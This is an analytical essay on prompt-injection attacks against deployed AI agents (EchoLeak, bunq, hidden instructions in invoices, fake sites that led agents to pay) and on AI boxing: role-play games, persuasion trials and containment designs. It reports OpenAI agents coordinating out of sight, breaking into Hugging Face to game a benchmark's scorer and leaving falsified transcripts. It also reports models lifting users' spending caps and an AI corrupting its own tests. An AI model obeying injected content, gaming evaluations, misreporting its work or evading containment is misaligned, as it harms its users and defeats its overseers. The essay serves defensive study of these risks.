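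### Asking a person to approve

When no rule can settle a case, most of these designs leave the decision to the user. With the payments agent, the clerk would have to approve or reject a new account number. A clerk who knows only what the invoice says can judge the number no better than the agent can, so approval helps only if the clerk gets information from elsewhere, such as by calling the supplier.

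It also requires the clerk's attention. Willison quotes CaMeL's designers, who acknowledge the burden on users and the risk of fatigue, and explains that people who face constant requests may start saying yes to everything. Even the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing message in 2025 while jet-lagged. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues likewise warn that overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. A strict policy that refers hundreds of honest invoices to a clerk could therefore make the clerk less likely to notice a forged one. An office would do better to reserve approval for rare and expensive decisions, such as a supplier's first payment to a new account.

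### When a bounded loss is enough

Defenders of these designs can reply that an office doesn't need to prevent every wrong payment. Ma and colleagues argue that an attacker may still get ROPE to choose the wrong trusted value, but can't introduce a value of their own, which limits the harm. In the accounts office, this might mean paying the wrong supplier, which is a problem but much better than paying a thief.

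The office can also limit how much money the agent can pay out. Suppose the agent may pay only accounts on file, up to 2,000 euros per invoice and 10,000 euros a day, and ordinary software enforces these rules. Even if hostile invoices controlled everything the model wrote, the office could lose at most 10,000 euros a day, and it would know which suppliers to ask for the money back. A low attack success rate doesn't limit the loss, because if one attack in 1,000 succeeds and nothing caps the payment, that attack could empty the account.

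Software vendors now give similar advice even though their models have become much harder to fool. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) tells security teams to keep an agent's tasks within permitted bounds, because a valid credential doesn't establish which actions someone has authorised.

The argument is strongest when losses are small, visible and reversible, as with many payments to known suppliers. It is weaker for an agent that handles medical records, because nobody can recall a leaked record, and a limit on the number of messages would not protect the first patient affected.

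## Attacks on AI agents in everyday use

AI agents now read their users' email, browse the web for them and answer questions about their bank accounts. Researchers have disclosed flaws in these products that could have let an attack succeed, and security teams have found attempted attacks in the form of hostile content on web pages and in email. Neither kind of evidence establishes that anyone was harmed, and only a small number of public cases involve confirmed harm.

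### Flaws that researchers disclosed

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which they named EchoLeak. Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's email and documents, so it has to read messages from outsiders. A single email could make Copilot pass confidential information to the sender (Reddy and Gujral, *EchoLeak*, 2025). The employee didn't have to click on anything; Copilot only had to retrieve the email later while answering a question.

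The attacker could have obtained much of what the employee could open. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* lists emails, OneDrive files, Teams chats and SharePoint documents among the data Copilot could access. Copilot could not send email on its own, and Microsoft had already installed safeguards, including a filter for injected instructions, but the attack got past them all. The information left through Copilot's answer, a legitimate channel in Lampson's sense.

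Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now removes some kinds of content from outside emails, and Microsoft reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using outside messages in certain contexts. Those options restore a boundary between Copilot and outside messages, but Copilot may then miss information the employee needs.

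Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind. It affected a real product, but no victim is known. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and reports no evidence of malicious use. Willison (2025) had already seen similar attacks on a dozen other products, so the flaw was not an isolated design mistake.

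Four research teams published more attacks on AI agents within about ten days in July 2026. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes one by Manifold Security against Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. Any other installed browser extension could make the assistant read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar, because the assistant did not check that the user had started the task. Manifold rated the flaw as high severity, or critical if the user had allowed the assistant to act without asking. The flaw was in ordinary software rather than in the model. Another July attack used poisoned memory, which is hostile content that an agent stores and reads again later.

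A case from April 2026 involved the Dutch bank bunq, whose AI assistant summarises customers' recent transactions. Each transaction includes a description written by whoever sent the money. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, report that a two-cent transfer could make the assistant deliver a convincing phishing message. They work for Blue41, a security company that tested the assistant and helped bunq secure it. The bank could have hidden the descriptions from the assistant, but customers often need them to know what a payment was for. The attack also relied on the customer believing the message, and customers might trust a message from the bank's own app more readily than an email from a stranger.

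### Hostile content on the web and in email

The most informative count of injected instructions on the web comes from Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), who do not sell security products. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, they searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of injected instructions. They then checked the matches to exclude tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. Among 1.2 billion addresses, they confirmed 12,075 injected instructions on 9,676 pages, or about 8 pages per million.

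Two other search services brought the total to 15,387 instructions. The table below groups them by purpose. Some instructions had more than one, so the figures add up to more than the total.

| Apparent purpose | Instructions found |
|---|---|
| Disrupt an AI system or spoil its output | 8,894 |
| Protect personal information or copyrighted text | 4,093 |
| Detect AI bots | 3,096 |
| Replace the AI system's task, for no clear reason | 2,632 |
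| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Obtain secrets | 13 |

Many of the people who planted these instructions were therefore defending their own websites against AI systems that collect text. In the Common Crawl data, the site's own operator wrote about 81% of the instructions. Only 48 of the 15,387 instructions tried to promote a job applicant, as the hidden line in the CV did.

The count is a lower limit. It leaves out most pages that require a login, and it can miss sites that show hostile text only to AI agents. Searching for typical phrases also misses attacks written as ordinary information, which were among the most successful in the experiments.

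Several sources indicate that attacks on AI agents are increasing, but none gives a reliable trend for the whole of 2026. Google scanned several editions of Common Crawl and reported in April 2026 that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It didn't publish the number of cases. Most of what it found was pranks, search-engine promotion or attempts to keep AI systems away, and the few attempts to steal data were crude.

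The best-known figure from later in the year is Microsoft's count of almost 10,000 attempted prompt injections in email over four weeks, which Touil (2026) reported in *Microsoft* in November. Microsoft sells the filter that produced the count. It began a public preview of this protection in July and planned general release for September, so the November figure has no obvious equivalent from early 2026 and cannot show how fast attacks grew.

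Earlier, one of Microsoft's detectors had recorded a sharp increase in emails containing invisible characters, a trick known from research on prompt injection. The increase began on 9 February 2026 and lasted about three months. Microsoft (2026) found that the sender was using the characters to get ordinary phishing emails past filters, not to address AI models, so the detector's alerts alone would have looked like a wave of prompt injection when there was none.

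Individual samples give a better idea of what attackers want. Barracuda, an email security company, found an invoice email with hidden text telling the AI that summarises the inbox to add a false urgent task about changing a supplier's payment details. The attacker hoped an employee would then wire them money. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that Barracuda did not say how widespread the phishing campaign was. The company recommends that a human approve payments and changes to suppliers' details.

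The security company Zscaler documented two campaigns on live websites in July 2026. One site posed as software documentation and told coding agents to buy a $3 licence key with cryptocurrency. Zscaler tested 26 models against it in an isolated environment, and four made the payment. The other site impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that two models judged the fake site legitimate when, as with the supplier's new bank account, they had no independent information to check it against. No model did so when Zscaler also supplied the genuine site.

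### Few confirmed losses

There are few well-documented losses from prompt injection against deployed agents. Nobody is known to have used EchoLeak against a victim, and the four payments to the fake documentation site took place in Zscaler's own tests. Google's scan found pages with malicious instructions but could not show whether any agent had followed them.

Some losses have probably gone unreported. EchoLeak would have given the employee no visible sign of a theft, and a company may never notice a $3 charge for a licence key. If an employee pays a thief because an AI summary marked the payment as urgent, the company will see a fraudulent invoice and an authorised transfer. If the company reports the loss at all, it will probably call it business email compromise. Somebody would have to keep the summary and compare it with the original email to discover the AI's part.

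Companies that run agents also have little reason to publicise a successful attack. METR, which evaluates AI models, has urged AI companies to log serious incidents of agent misbehaviour systematically and to let independent researchers investigate or review the worst. It has documented dozens of such incidents across all the major AI companies, The Decoder reports. In those cases the agents acted on their own initiative, but the same logs would help identify agents that an outsider had misled.

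### Agents that influenced one another

In July 2026, in a confirmed breach, agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and data. The agents influenced one another through material they read, but no hostile outsider had written that material.

Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, summarises an investigation that he and two METR employees carried out on OpenAI's premises into agents the company had been testing on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had placed in separate environments used a message board that it had not authorised. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

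OpenAI first said that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the benchmark. METR's investigators concluded that the main motive was to learn how the scoring program worked. The agents had found a general way to cheat within four hours, then spent days working together to get the scoring program to accept it.

We can't tell from the number of participants how many agents joined because of the messages. The agents had similar tasks and presumably similar training, so some might have tried the same thing alone. At least one agent learned of the attack, judged it malicious and refused to take part. But coordination over several days would have been impossible if the agents had really been isolated, and each agent's behaviour could now depend on what hundreds of others had written.

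The agents did not need to read the board for their assigned work, so OpenAI could have blocked it without defeating the purpose of the test, whereas an accounts office has to read invoices. The agents on the board also shared a goal, while the sender of a false invoice wants something the office does not. The OpenAI case is more relevant to companies that deploy teams of agents, because those agents have to read one another's messages to divide up the work. A company that treats each agent as separately contained may underestimate how far one agent's mistake can spread.

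The investigators relied on transcripts to reconstruct what the agents had done, and 7% of the transcripts they examined were falsified. OpenAI could also redact the published report, although METR says in its opening statement, reposted by beSpacific, that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it.

### Why recorded harm is lower than laboratory rates suggest

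In the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues described, 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. If the roughly 10,000 emails that Microsoft counted had all reached such models and succeeded at the same rates, 50 to 850 of them would have changed what a model did. Models can still be fooled, so robustness alone does not explain why few losses have been documented. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (November 2026) reported that nine of the ten leading models tested by researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale had lifted spending caps set by their users.

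One reason for the gap is that most attacks outside the laboratory are poor. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injected instructions, and that 99% simply tried to replace the model's task. Developers have trained their models to resist this kind of text. The researchers chose 100 of the instructions and had 13 models summarise the pages containing them, in four formats. The models followed the injected instructions in 81 of 5,200 runs, or about 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 8%, for small models that received the page as plain text. Attacks work much better when attackers put in more effort. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's adapted emails nearly always worked, while their fixed ones rarely did. The attacks found on the web look much more like the fixed emails.

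Attackers have also had easier ways to make money. Business email compromise cost its victims billions of dollars in 2025 without anyone having to fool an AI model. Google suggests that criminals considered prompt injection exotic and difficult, and that even a compromised AI system often couldn't carry out a harmful action reliably. This may be changing. Proofpoint, another company that sells email security, says criminals now advertise prompt injection tools by subscription (Tarre, 2026, *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*). If attackers can buy a tool that adapts each message to its target, the low success rate of today's copied instructions will be a poor guide to how often future attacks succeed.

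Limited permissions make many successful injections harmless. An assistant that can only summarise a page may produce a bad summary, but a person still has to act on it. Zscaler's test agent could spend money, so an injection that fooled the model led directly to a payment. Users remove the human step when they let an agent act without asking, as the higher severity rating for Claude for Chrome reflects.

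Defenders also stop some attacks before they do damage. Microsoft's email filter quarantines messages it identifies with high confidence as prompt injection, before AI systems process them. Microsoft (2025) also describes ordinary software that blocks known ways of getting data out, even if the model has already obeyed the attacker. But the number of attacks a filter catches doesn't show how many it misses, and EchoLeak got past several such defences. An attacker who has studied one company's suppliers and payment routine might send only one email, which would hardly affect any of these counts.

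## AI boxing: arguments, role-play games and persuasion trials

In AI boxing, a powerful AI system writes and a person, the gatekeeper, reads. This reverses the roles in the attacks on deployed agents, where people wrote hostile text and a machine read it. Most of the literature predates today's language models and deals with superintelligent systems, none of which were available to test. The evidence consists of arguments, a few dozen role-play games and, more recently, large trials of how well ordinary language models persuade people.

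### Why a useful box lets influence out

In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined "Oracle AI", a boxed AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

Suppose an accounts office asks an oracle how to cut its costs. The oracle recommends a cheaper paper supplier, and the manager switches. The oracle has no network connection and has not moved any money, but it has changed who gets paid. The office could prevent this by ignoring the answer, but then it would have no reason to ask. An oracle is useful only if somebody reads its answers and acts on them, and a harmful answer takes effect in the same way.

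The philosopher David Chalmers considered AI systems that live in a simulated world inside a computer. He called a simulation from which nothing escapes "leakproof", and concluded that it is impossible or at least pointless, because observing it already lets information out. Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, took up the problem and proposed a protocol for communicating with a confined AI. He hoped it would delay harm while letting people benefit from the system, a more modest aim than permanent confinement.

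Chalmers also wanted to stop information from getting in. An AI that knows a lot about human psychology can work out how to get its observers to release it, so he advised against talking to the system or giving it human texts. This would make persuasion harder, but it would also prevent the AI from answering most of the questions people want to ask. An AI that has never read about human bodies can't suggest a treatment for a disease. The advice can't be applied to language models, because they learn from human writing. Chalmers thought confining a superintelligence would almost certainly fail, but he was more hopeful about the early stages, when the systems are closer to human ability.

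The AI Alignment Forum's wiki page *AI Boxing (Containment)* lists some of the things a boxed AI might tell its gatekeeper. It could offer wealth, claim to need outside resources to cure all diseases, or predict a disaster and, after it happened, claim that it could have prevented it. Unlike a forged invoice, the prediction is true, so a gatekeeper who checks it will find that the AI was right and may trust it more. But the gatekeeper needs to know what the AI would do with its freedom. An accurate forecast, or even a real cure for cancer, would be evidence of the AI's ability but would not settle that question.

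### A message from space

Hippke and Learned (2018), in *Interstellar Communication. IX. Message Decontamination Is Impossible*, apply the same reasoning to the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. Suppose a radio telescope picks up a long message from another civilisation. Nobody on Earth can question the sender, and the message is useless unless somebody reads it. Richard Carrigan had suggested in 2004 and 2006 that such signals might need decontaminating, and that researchers should analyse them on isolated computers. Hippke and Learned argue that these precautions cannot guarantee that a message is safe.

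A simple message poses little technical risk. If it is a picture made of black and white dots, people can print it and study it on paper. Any harm would then have to come from its meaning. A threat to destroy the Sun could cause panic whether or not it was true.

Reading a more complex message requires a computer, which may expose the reader to code from the sender. If the sender compressed the message to save transmission time, the instructions for unpacking it are a program, possibly with billions of steps, too many to carry out by hand. Even typesetting commands for mathematical formulas can amount to a full programming language. As with invoices that contain programs, no general check could approve every harmless program and reject every harmful one.

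The recipients could refuse to run any code and read only the pictures and plain text. Hippke and Learned recommend such formats for humanity's own transmissions, so that nobody at the other end needs an advanced computer. What recipients would lose by refusing depends on the message. In Hippke and Learned's main scenario, the senders claim to include a galactic library in the form of an AI that will learn the reader's language and answer questions, and recipients could not use it without running code.

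In one thought experiment, a government runs the AI on a computer on the Moon, with remote-controlled fusion bombs in place to destroy it. This safeguard works only as long as the people in charge of the bombs are willing to use them. The AI offers a cure for cancer in return for 10% more computing power. The trade seems reasonable, but it leads to further trades with no obvious place to stop. If the cure turns out to be a design for microscopic robots, people have to decide whether to build something they don't understand. The AI might also make a private offer to a guard whose daughter is dying. If news of the experiment got out, a movement might form to free the AI, and a democratic government might find it hard to resist.

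This scenario is hypothetical, and each step depends on people giving in. It does show that a gatekeeper can come under pressure from people outside the conversation who have never read anything the AI wrote. It also assumes that only one government has the message. If the signal repeats and amateurs can receive it, no single group can keep it from being read.

### From a small chance of escape to a certain one

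Hippke and Learned then argue that if the AI has some chance of escaping in any one period, it will eventually be free. This is true if the chance stays the same and the experiment never ends. More generally, let *p*ₖ be the chance that the AI escapes in period *k*, given that it has not escaped before. Then

P(still contained after *n* periods) = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

If an AI has a 0.1% chance of escaping each day, it has about a 3% chance of escaping within 30 days and a 97% chance within ten years. The probability that it is still contained approaches zero as the number of days increases.

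An AI with some chance of escaping each day may still never escape if that chance shrinks fast enough. Suppose it is 1% on the first day and halves every day after that. The daily chances add up to no more than 2%, so the AI has at least a 98% chance of staying contained forever, although its chance of escape is never zero. If the chances fall more slowly, as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the probability of containment after *n* days is 1/(*n* + 1), which still falls to zero. The AI has a nonzero probability of staying contained forever only if the sum of all the chances is finite.

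Nobody knows which pattern a real box would follow. Engineers may fix flaws as they find them, and gatekeepers may get better at recognising manipulation. But the AI may also learn about its gatekeepers, who may grow bored or become fond of it. Planning an end date is more dependable than hoping the risk will decline. If the operators run the AI for 30 days and then delete it, the calculated risk stops at 3%, provided they do delete it and its answers have carried nothing harmful out of the box.

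That argument applies to a single experiment. If 100 independent teams each ran a 30-day experiment at the same daily risk, the chance of at least one escape would be about 95%. A laboratory can limit its own risk by ending its experiment, but the total risk depends on how many others start one.

Despite their paper's title, Hippke and Learned strongly encourage people to read an incoming message, because they consider the risk very small and the potential benefit very large. This is in tension with their claim that an imprisoned AI would eventually get out. If escape is certain, the risk can be small only if hostile senders are rare or an escaped AI would probably do no harm. They suggest that a friendly sender may be much more likely than a malicious one, but they have no data on extraterrestrial civilisations, so their recommendation depends on a guess about senders, not on confidence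 in the box.

### The AI-box games

Many people first reply to these arguments that the gatekeeper can just say no. In 2002 the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky began challenging them to a game. He played a boxed AI and the other person played the gatekeeper, in a private text chat that had to last at least two hours. If the gatekeeper had not agreed to release the AI by the end, Yudkowsky paid a small sum.

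Yudkowsky won the first game, in March 2002, for $10, and the second, in July, for $20. His essay *Shut up and do the impossible!* reports three more, played after people began offering him stakes of thousands of dollars. He accepted after checking that they could afford to lose the money. He won the first of these games and lost the next two, then stopped because he disliked what losing did to him. In total, he secured release in three of five games.

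Justin Corwin ran a longer series of 26 games. According to the AI Alignment Forum page, gatekeepers released both Corwin and Yudkowsky in many games but not all. Corwin set no time limit and approached his subjects himself, whereas Yudkowsky's opponents had come to him.

Later games also produced wins for both sides. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reports one win as the gatekeeper and one as the AI. Tuxedage lost another two games, one of which lasted two and a half hours and ran to about 13,000 words. A win in that game would have earned the AI player's side an extra $750. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, a gatekeeper describes giving in with no money at stake.

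### What the games can show

The games are good evidence against one claim, that a person who has firmly decided to say no cannot be talked out of it, because a single honest counterexample refutes it. The players Yudkowsky chose for his early games had said they could not imagine how even a superhuman AI would persuade them, yet within an evening two of them agreed to release an AI played by a human.

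Yudkowsky's five AI-box games are poor evidence about how often a gatekeeper would give in, and he himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". With three releases in five games, a standard 95% confidence interval for the release rate runs from about 15% to 95%, and even that assumes the players were a random sample of a larger group. They were volunteers from a small online community interested in AI. Yudkowsky thought the players in his last three games were mostly curious and did not sincerely believe that no AI could persuade them. Those games were also played for very different amounts of money from the first two, so nobody can tell whether the higher stakes, the different players or luck explains why he lost more often in them.

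He has also kept the conversations secret. His rules forbid either player to reveal anything except the outcome unless both agree. He wanted to stop sceptics from reading a transcript and deciding that they would have resisted the argument. This is a reasonable worry, but it means that nobody else can tell whether the gatekeepers gave in to an argument that a real AI could use or to something that works only in a game. He has said that he used no clever trick and did it "the hard way", which would teach an organisation that wanted to train gatekeepers almost nothing.

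The rules that Yudkowsky wrote after his second game favour the AI player in some ways. The gatekeeper must keep talking, has sole authority to release the AI and may not consult friends. If the gatekeeper tests the AI's supposed cancer cure, the AI player decides what the test finds. A real gatekeeper could go home, ask a colleague or have a laboratory test the cure independently.

Other rules make the AI player's job harder. The gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly and voluntarily, so trickery doesn't count. It also doesn't count as a release if the gatekeeper accepts the blueprint for a dangerous machine, or gives the AI a limited internet connection that a real AI could obviously use to escape. The AI player is also only human and usually has one evening, whereas a real gatekeeper might do the job for years.

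The game's rule that accepting a blueprint from the AI doesn't count as releasing it leaves out what is probably the more serious danger. A gatekeeper can follow a fixed policy of never releasing the AI without understanding anything it writes, and can win the game by typing "no" for two hours. But refusing all of the AI's designs, programs and advice would defeat the purpose of running it.

### How far conversation moves people

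Researchers have since measured persuasion by real AI systems on much larger groups. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on 76,977 people in the United Kingdom, with the models arguing for positions on 707 political issues. Across the conditions tested, a conversation moved people's agreement by about 9 points on average on a 100-point scale. When the researchers combined the methods that worked best, the estimated effect rose to about 16 points, or 26 among people who initially disagreed.

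Training a model to persuade raised its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and changing its instructions raised it by up to 27%. Using a larger model or tailoring the arguments to the individual made less difference. The most persuasive models packed their messages with factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made those claims less accurate. This is a problem for anyone relying on careful gatekeepers, because careful readers respond to facts. A gatekeeper who can't check 20 claims in a few minutes may be worse off than one who ignores them all.

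Effects on established loyalties can be smaller. In a 2025 study by Lin and colleagues, 2,306 Americans talked to a chatbot about the 2024 presidential election. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. The researchers found effects of around 10 points in similar experiments in Canada and Poland.

We can't use a change of a few points in an opinion to estimate how often a gatekeeper would break a rule. The participants had no duty to resist and lost nothing by changing their minds. Someone could move from 30 to 46 on a question about taxes and still vote as before. A gatekeeper's decision is closer to a yes or no, so a small change in opinion might have no effect on someone far from releasing the AI but be decisive for someone already wavering.

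*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), by Schoenegger and colleagues, comes somewhat closer because it measured choices. In the experiment, 1,242 people took part in an online quiz that paid quiz takers more for correct answers. Quiz takers chatted with a persuader, either another person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who tried to steer them to a right or wrong answer. Human persuaders could earn a bonus for succeeding. Quiz takers chose the persuader's preferred answer about 68% of the time when the persuader was the model and 60% when it was a person. When the model argued for wrong answers, it reduced quiz takers' accuracy by about 15 percentage points, roughly twice as much as human persuaders did.

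The quiz takers often followed bad advice even though they had a financial reason to resist it. But they had to choose an answer, and when they didn't know the right one, the persuader was their best source of information. A gatekeeper deciding whether to release an AI has a safe default and doesn't need the AI's help to choose it. The quiz is more like deciding whether an AI's advice on a technical question is sound, a part of the gatekeeper's job that the AI-box games leave out. The result probably understates what current models could do, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a 2024 model.

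### Training people to resist

A gatekeeper would presumably be trained, and the closest large test of such training comes from phishing. In an eight-month randomised experiment, Ho and colleagues (2025) sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees at UC San Diego Health, and reported the results in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*. Some employees who fell for a message received training, while a control group received none. The two groups' failure rates differed by only 1.7 percentage points on average.

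The content of the message mattered much more than the training. About 2% of recipients clicked a link to update their Outlook password, but about 31% clicked a link about a supposed change in the holiday policy. By the end of the study, more than half of the employees had clicked at least one link. An organisation that tested its staff only with the password message would have greatly overestimated how well they resisted deception.

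A gatekeeper's task would be easier than the hospital staff's in some ways and harder in others. Hospital staff read email quickly between other tasks, most of it is harmless, and clicking a link is a small act. A gatekeeper would know that the text came from a potentially hostile AI, would have time to think, and would be making an obviously important decision. But an AI could reply to objections and tailor its arguments to the gatekeeper, whereas the phishing emails could not reply and were not rewritten for each employee. The study suggests that a short course is unlikely to turn ordinary staff into reliable gatekeepers. It is much weaker evidence about a small group of specialists who practise regularly and work under strict procedures.

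Adding gatekeepers helps only if they must agree before the AI is released. Suppose each of five gatekeepers has an independent 5% chance of giving in. The chance of release is about 23% if any one of them can release the AI, and about 1 in 3 million if all five must agree. Independence is unrealistic, since an argument that works on one may work on the others, but the difference is large enough to matter even if the gatekeepers are fairly alike. Yudkowsky proposed variants of his game in which the AI has to persuade a committee, or can talk secretly to each member, but he did not run them. A committee also slows every decision and may start approving routine answers without reading them properly, as overloaded users do with an agent's requests.

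### Narrower answers

Engineers can restrict what the AI can write instead of training the reader. If it can choose only among eight options, its choice carries at most three bits, which is too few to hold a long argument for why the gatekeeper should release it, or a file that exploits a flaw in the program displaying it. But somebody has to think of the eight options in advance, so the AI can't propose a treatment or a design that nobody has considered.

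A very short answer can still do harm if someone acts on it. Yampolskiy's proposal deals with this by limiting the questions too. A "safe question" is one that people could answer without the AI, given enough time, so the AI only speeds up the work. In his example, a scientist has two possible cures for cancer that seem equally promising. Each would take about three years to develop and test, so trying the wrong one first would delay the cure by that long. The AI needs only one bit to recommend which to try first.

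Suppose exactly one of the two works. A scientist who tosses a coin gets the cure after four and a half years on average. An honest and accurate AI shortens the wait to three years, and a hostile one that knows the right answer lengthens it to six. The AI can therefore delay the cure by at most one and a half years on average compared with tossing a coin, and the scientist knows this limit before asking.

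Limiting an AI to yes-or-no answers offers less protection as people ask more questions. A thousand answers can carry up to a thousand bits, and a hostile AI could use them to steer a research programme towards a result that no single answer would reveal. Yampolskiy suggests that a group of experts review each question, but they would also need to consider the combined effect of the answers. People will also be tempted to relax the limit. Scientists who have seen the AI pick the right cure several times will want to ask it why, and an explanation needs far more than one bit.

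Some longer answers are easy to check. Finding the factors of a very large number can be extremely hard, but anyone with a computer can multiply the proposed factors and see whether they give the original number. A small program can check a mathematical proof if the AI writes every step in a strict formal language. The gatekeeper then has to trust the checker but not the AI. The clerk's phone call to a supplier serves the same purpose in the accounts office.

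A correct answer can still carry a hidden message. If a theorem has 1,024 acceptable proofs, the AI's choice among them can convey ten bits, and real proofs can differ in far more ways than that. The operators could have the checker report only that a valid proof exists and then delete the proof. They would learn that the theorem is true but not why, and mathematicians may be more interested in why. Most practical questions have no easy check. A new drug still needs clinical trials, and a five-year trial cannot reveal an effect that appears after ten years.

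### Running the AI under encryption

In 2010 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a cryptographic box based on fully homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. The machine running the AI would handle only encrypted data, and its operators would keep the key elsewhere. Because the AI's computations would look like noise to anyone without the key, a guard watching the machine could not read them, and the AI could not usefully signal through the machine's memory or behaviour.

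This deals with many of the covert channels that Lampson thought nobody could list completely, but it does nothing about the legitimate channel. The operators still have to decrypt an answer and decide what to do with it, and encryption doesn't make that answer any truer or less persuasive. They would still need a narrow output or a reliable check. Calculating with encrypted data also usually takes thousands of times as long as ordinary calculation, or more, which a developer whose AI model already fills a data centre could not afford. The operators would also lose the chance to inspect the AI as it works, which is one of the main reasons for putting it in a box.

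### Light, medium and heavy containment

In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy treat the choice among such measures as a trade-off between security and usability. Both this paper and their earlier one, *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), distinguish light, medium and heavy containment. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.) Under heavy containment, the AI cannot send messages complex enough to manipulate anyone. Christiano's box belongs at this end of the scale. Lighter containment lets researchers keep more of their usual tools but gives the AI more ways to influence them.

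Convenience also affects security. Researchers may not use a box that is incompatible with their software or too awkward to set up. Babcock and colleagues are more worried about a box that works well until researchers hit a limitation and disable an important protection to get around it. A less restrictive box that researchers leave intact may therefore be safer in practice than a stricter one whose protections they keep disabling.

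Babcock and colleagues want to test whether an AI is safe, and an air gap is not enough for that because a disconnected AI could still tamper with the tests, the monitoring software or the hardware. The gatekeeper might then read an honest-looking report of a test that the AI had corrupted. Software boxes have flaws too. People had found critical ones within the previous two years in every major product that Babcock and colleagues looked at, and they kept finding more. The team saw no reason to think that any of these products could withstand an attacker more intelligent than its builders.

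Babcock and colleagues recommend combining several mechanisms, so that a flaw in one does not let the AI out, and adding tripwires, which shut the AI down or raise an alarm when it does something suspicious. If an alarm quotes what the AI wrote, the AI can use it to reach whoever is on duty. The alarm may therefore have to leave out the details, which would give staff less to go on when deciding whether it was serious. Babcock and colleagues also want to know which channels might carry messages to untrained people near the system, such as a technician reading an error log. Yudkowsky's game excludes this possibility by giving one gatekeeper sole control.

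Layers of containment are most useful when they fail for different reasons. A narrow output, a time limit and a committee protect against different things, so an argument that persuades the committee doesn't extend the time limit. Five software boxes built on the same operating system offer less protection than five independent layers, because they can share its flaws. None of these combinations has a measured failure rate. When these proposals appeared, nobody could test them against the attacker that matters most, an AI more capable than its testers.

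Babcock and colleagues agree that containment is not a long-term solution. They see it as a tool for testing an AI while developers work on making it safe without a box, for instance by having it learn human values or accept correction. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) calls limits on an AI's capabilities temporary at best. He also argues that nobody can fully control a superintelligence, and that partial safety doesn't exist when the possible harm is human extinction.

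The last claim seems too strong. A box that reduces the chance of a disaster from 10% to 1% during a month of testing is valuable, even if it could not hold the same AI for a century. Yampolskiy's paper also quotes Yudkowsky's distinction between things mathematically proven to be impossible and things people call impossible because they can't see a way to do them. The prediction that a superintelligence would always talk its way out treats containment as impossible in the second sense. Nobody has proved the prediction, and the games and trials do not come close to testing it. But an organisation that plans to rely on a gatekeeper for years would need evidence that gatekeepers can hold out that long, and the evidence so far comes from a handful of people who refused for about two hours.
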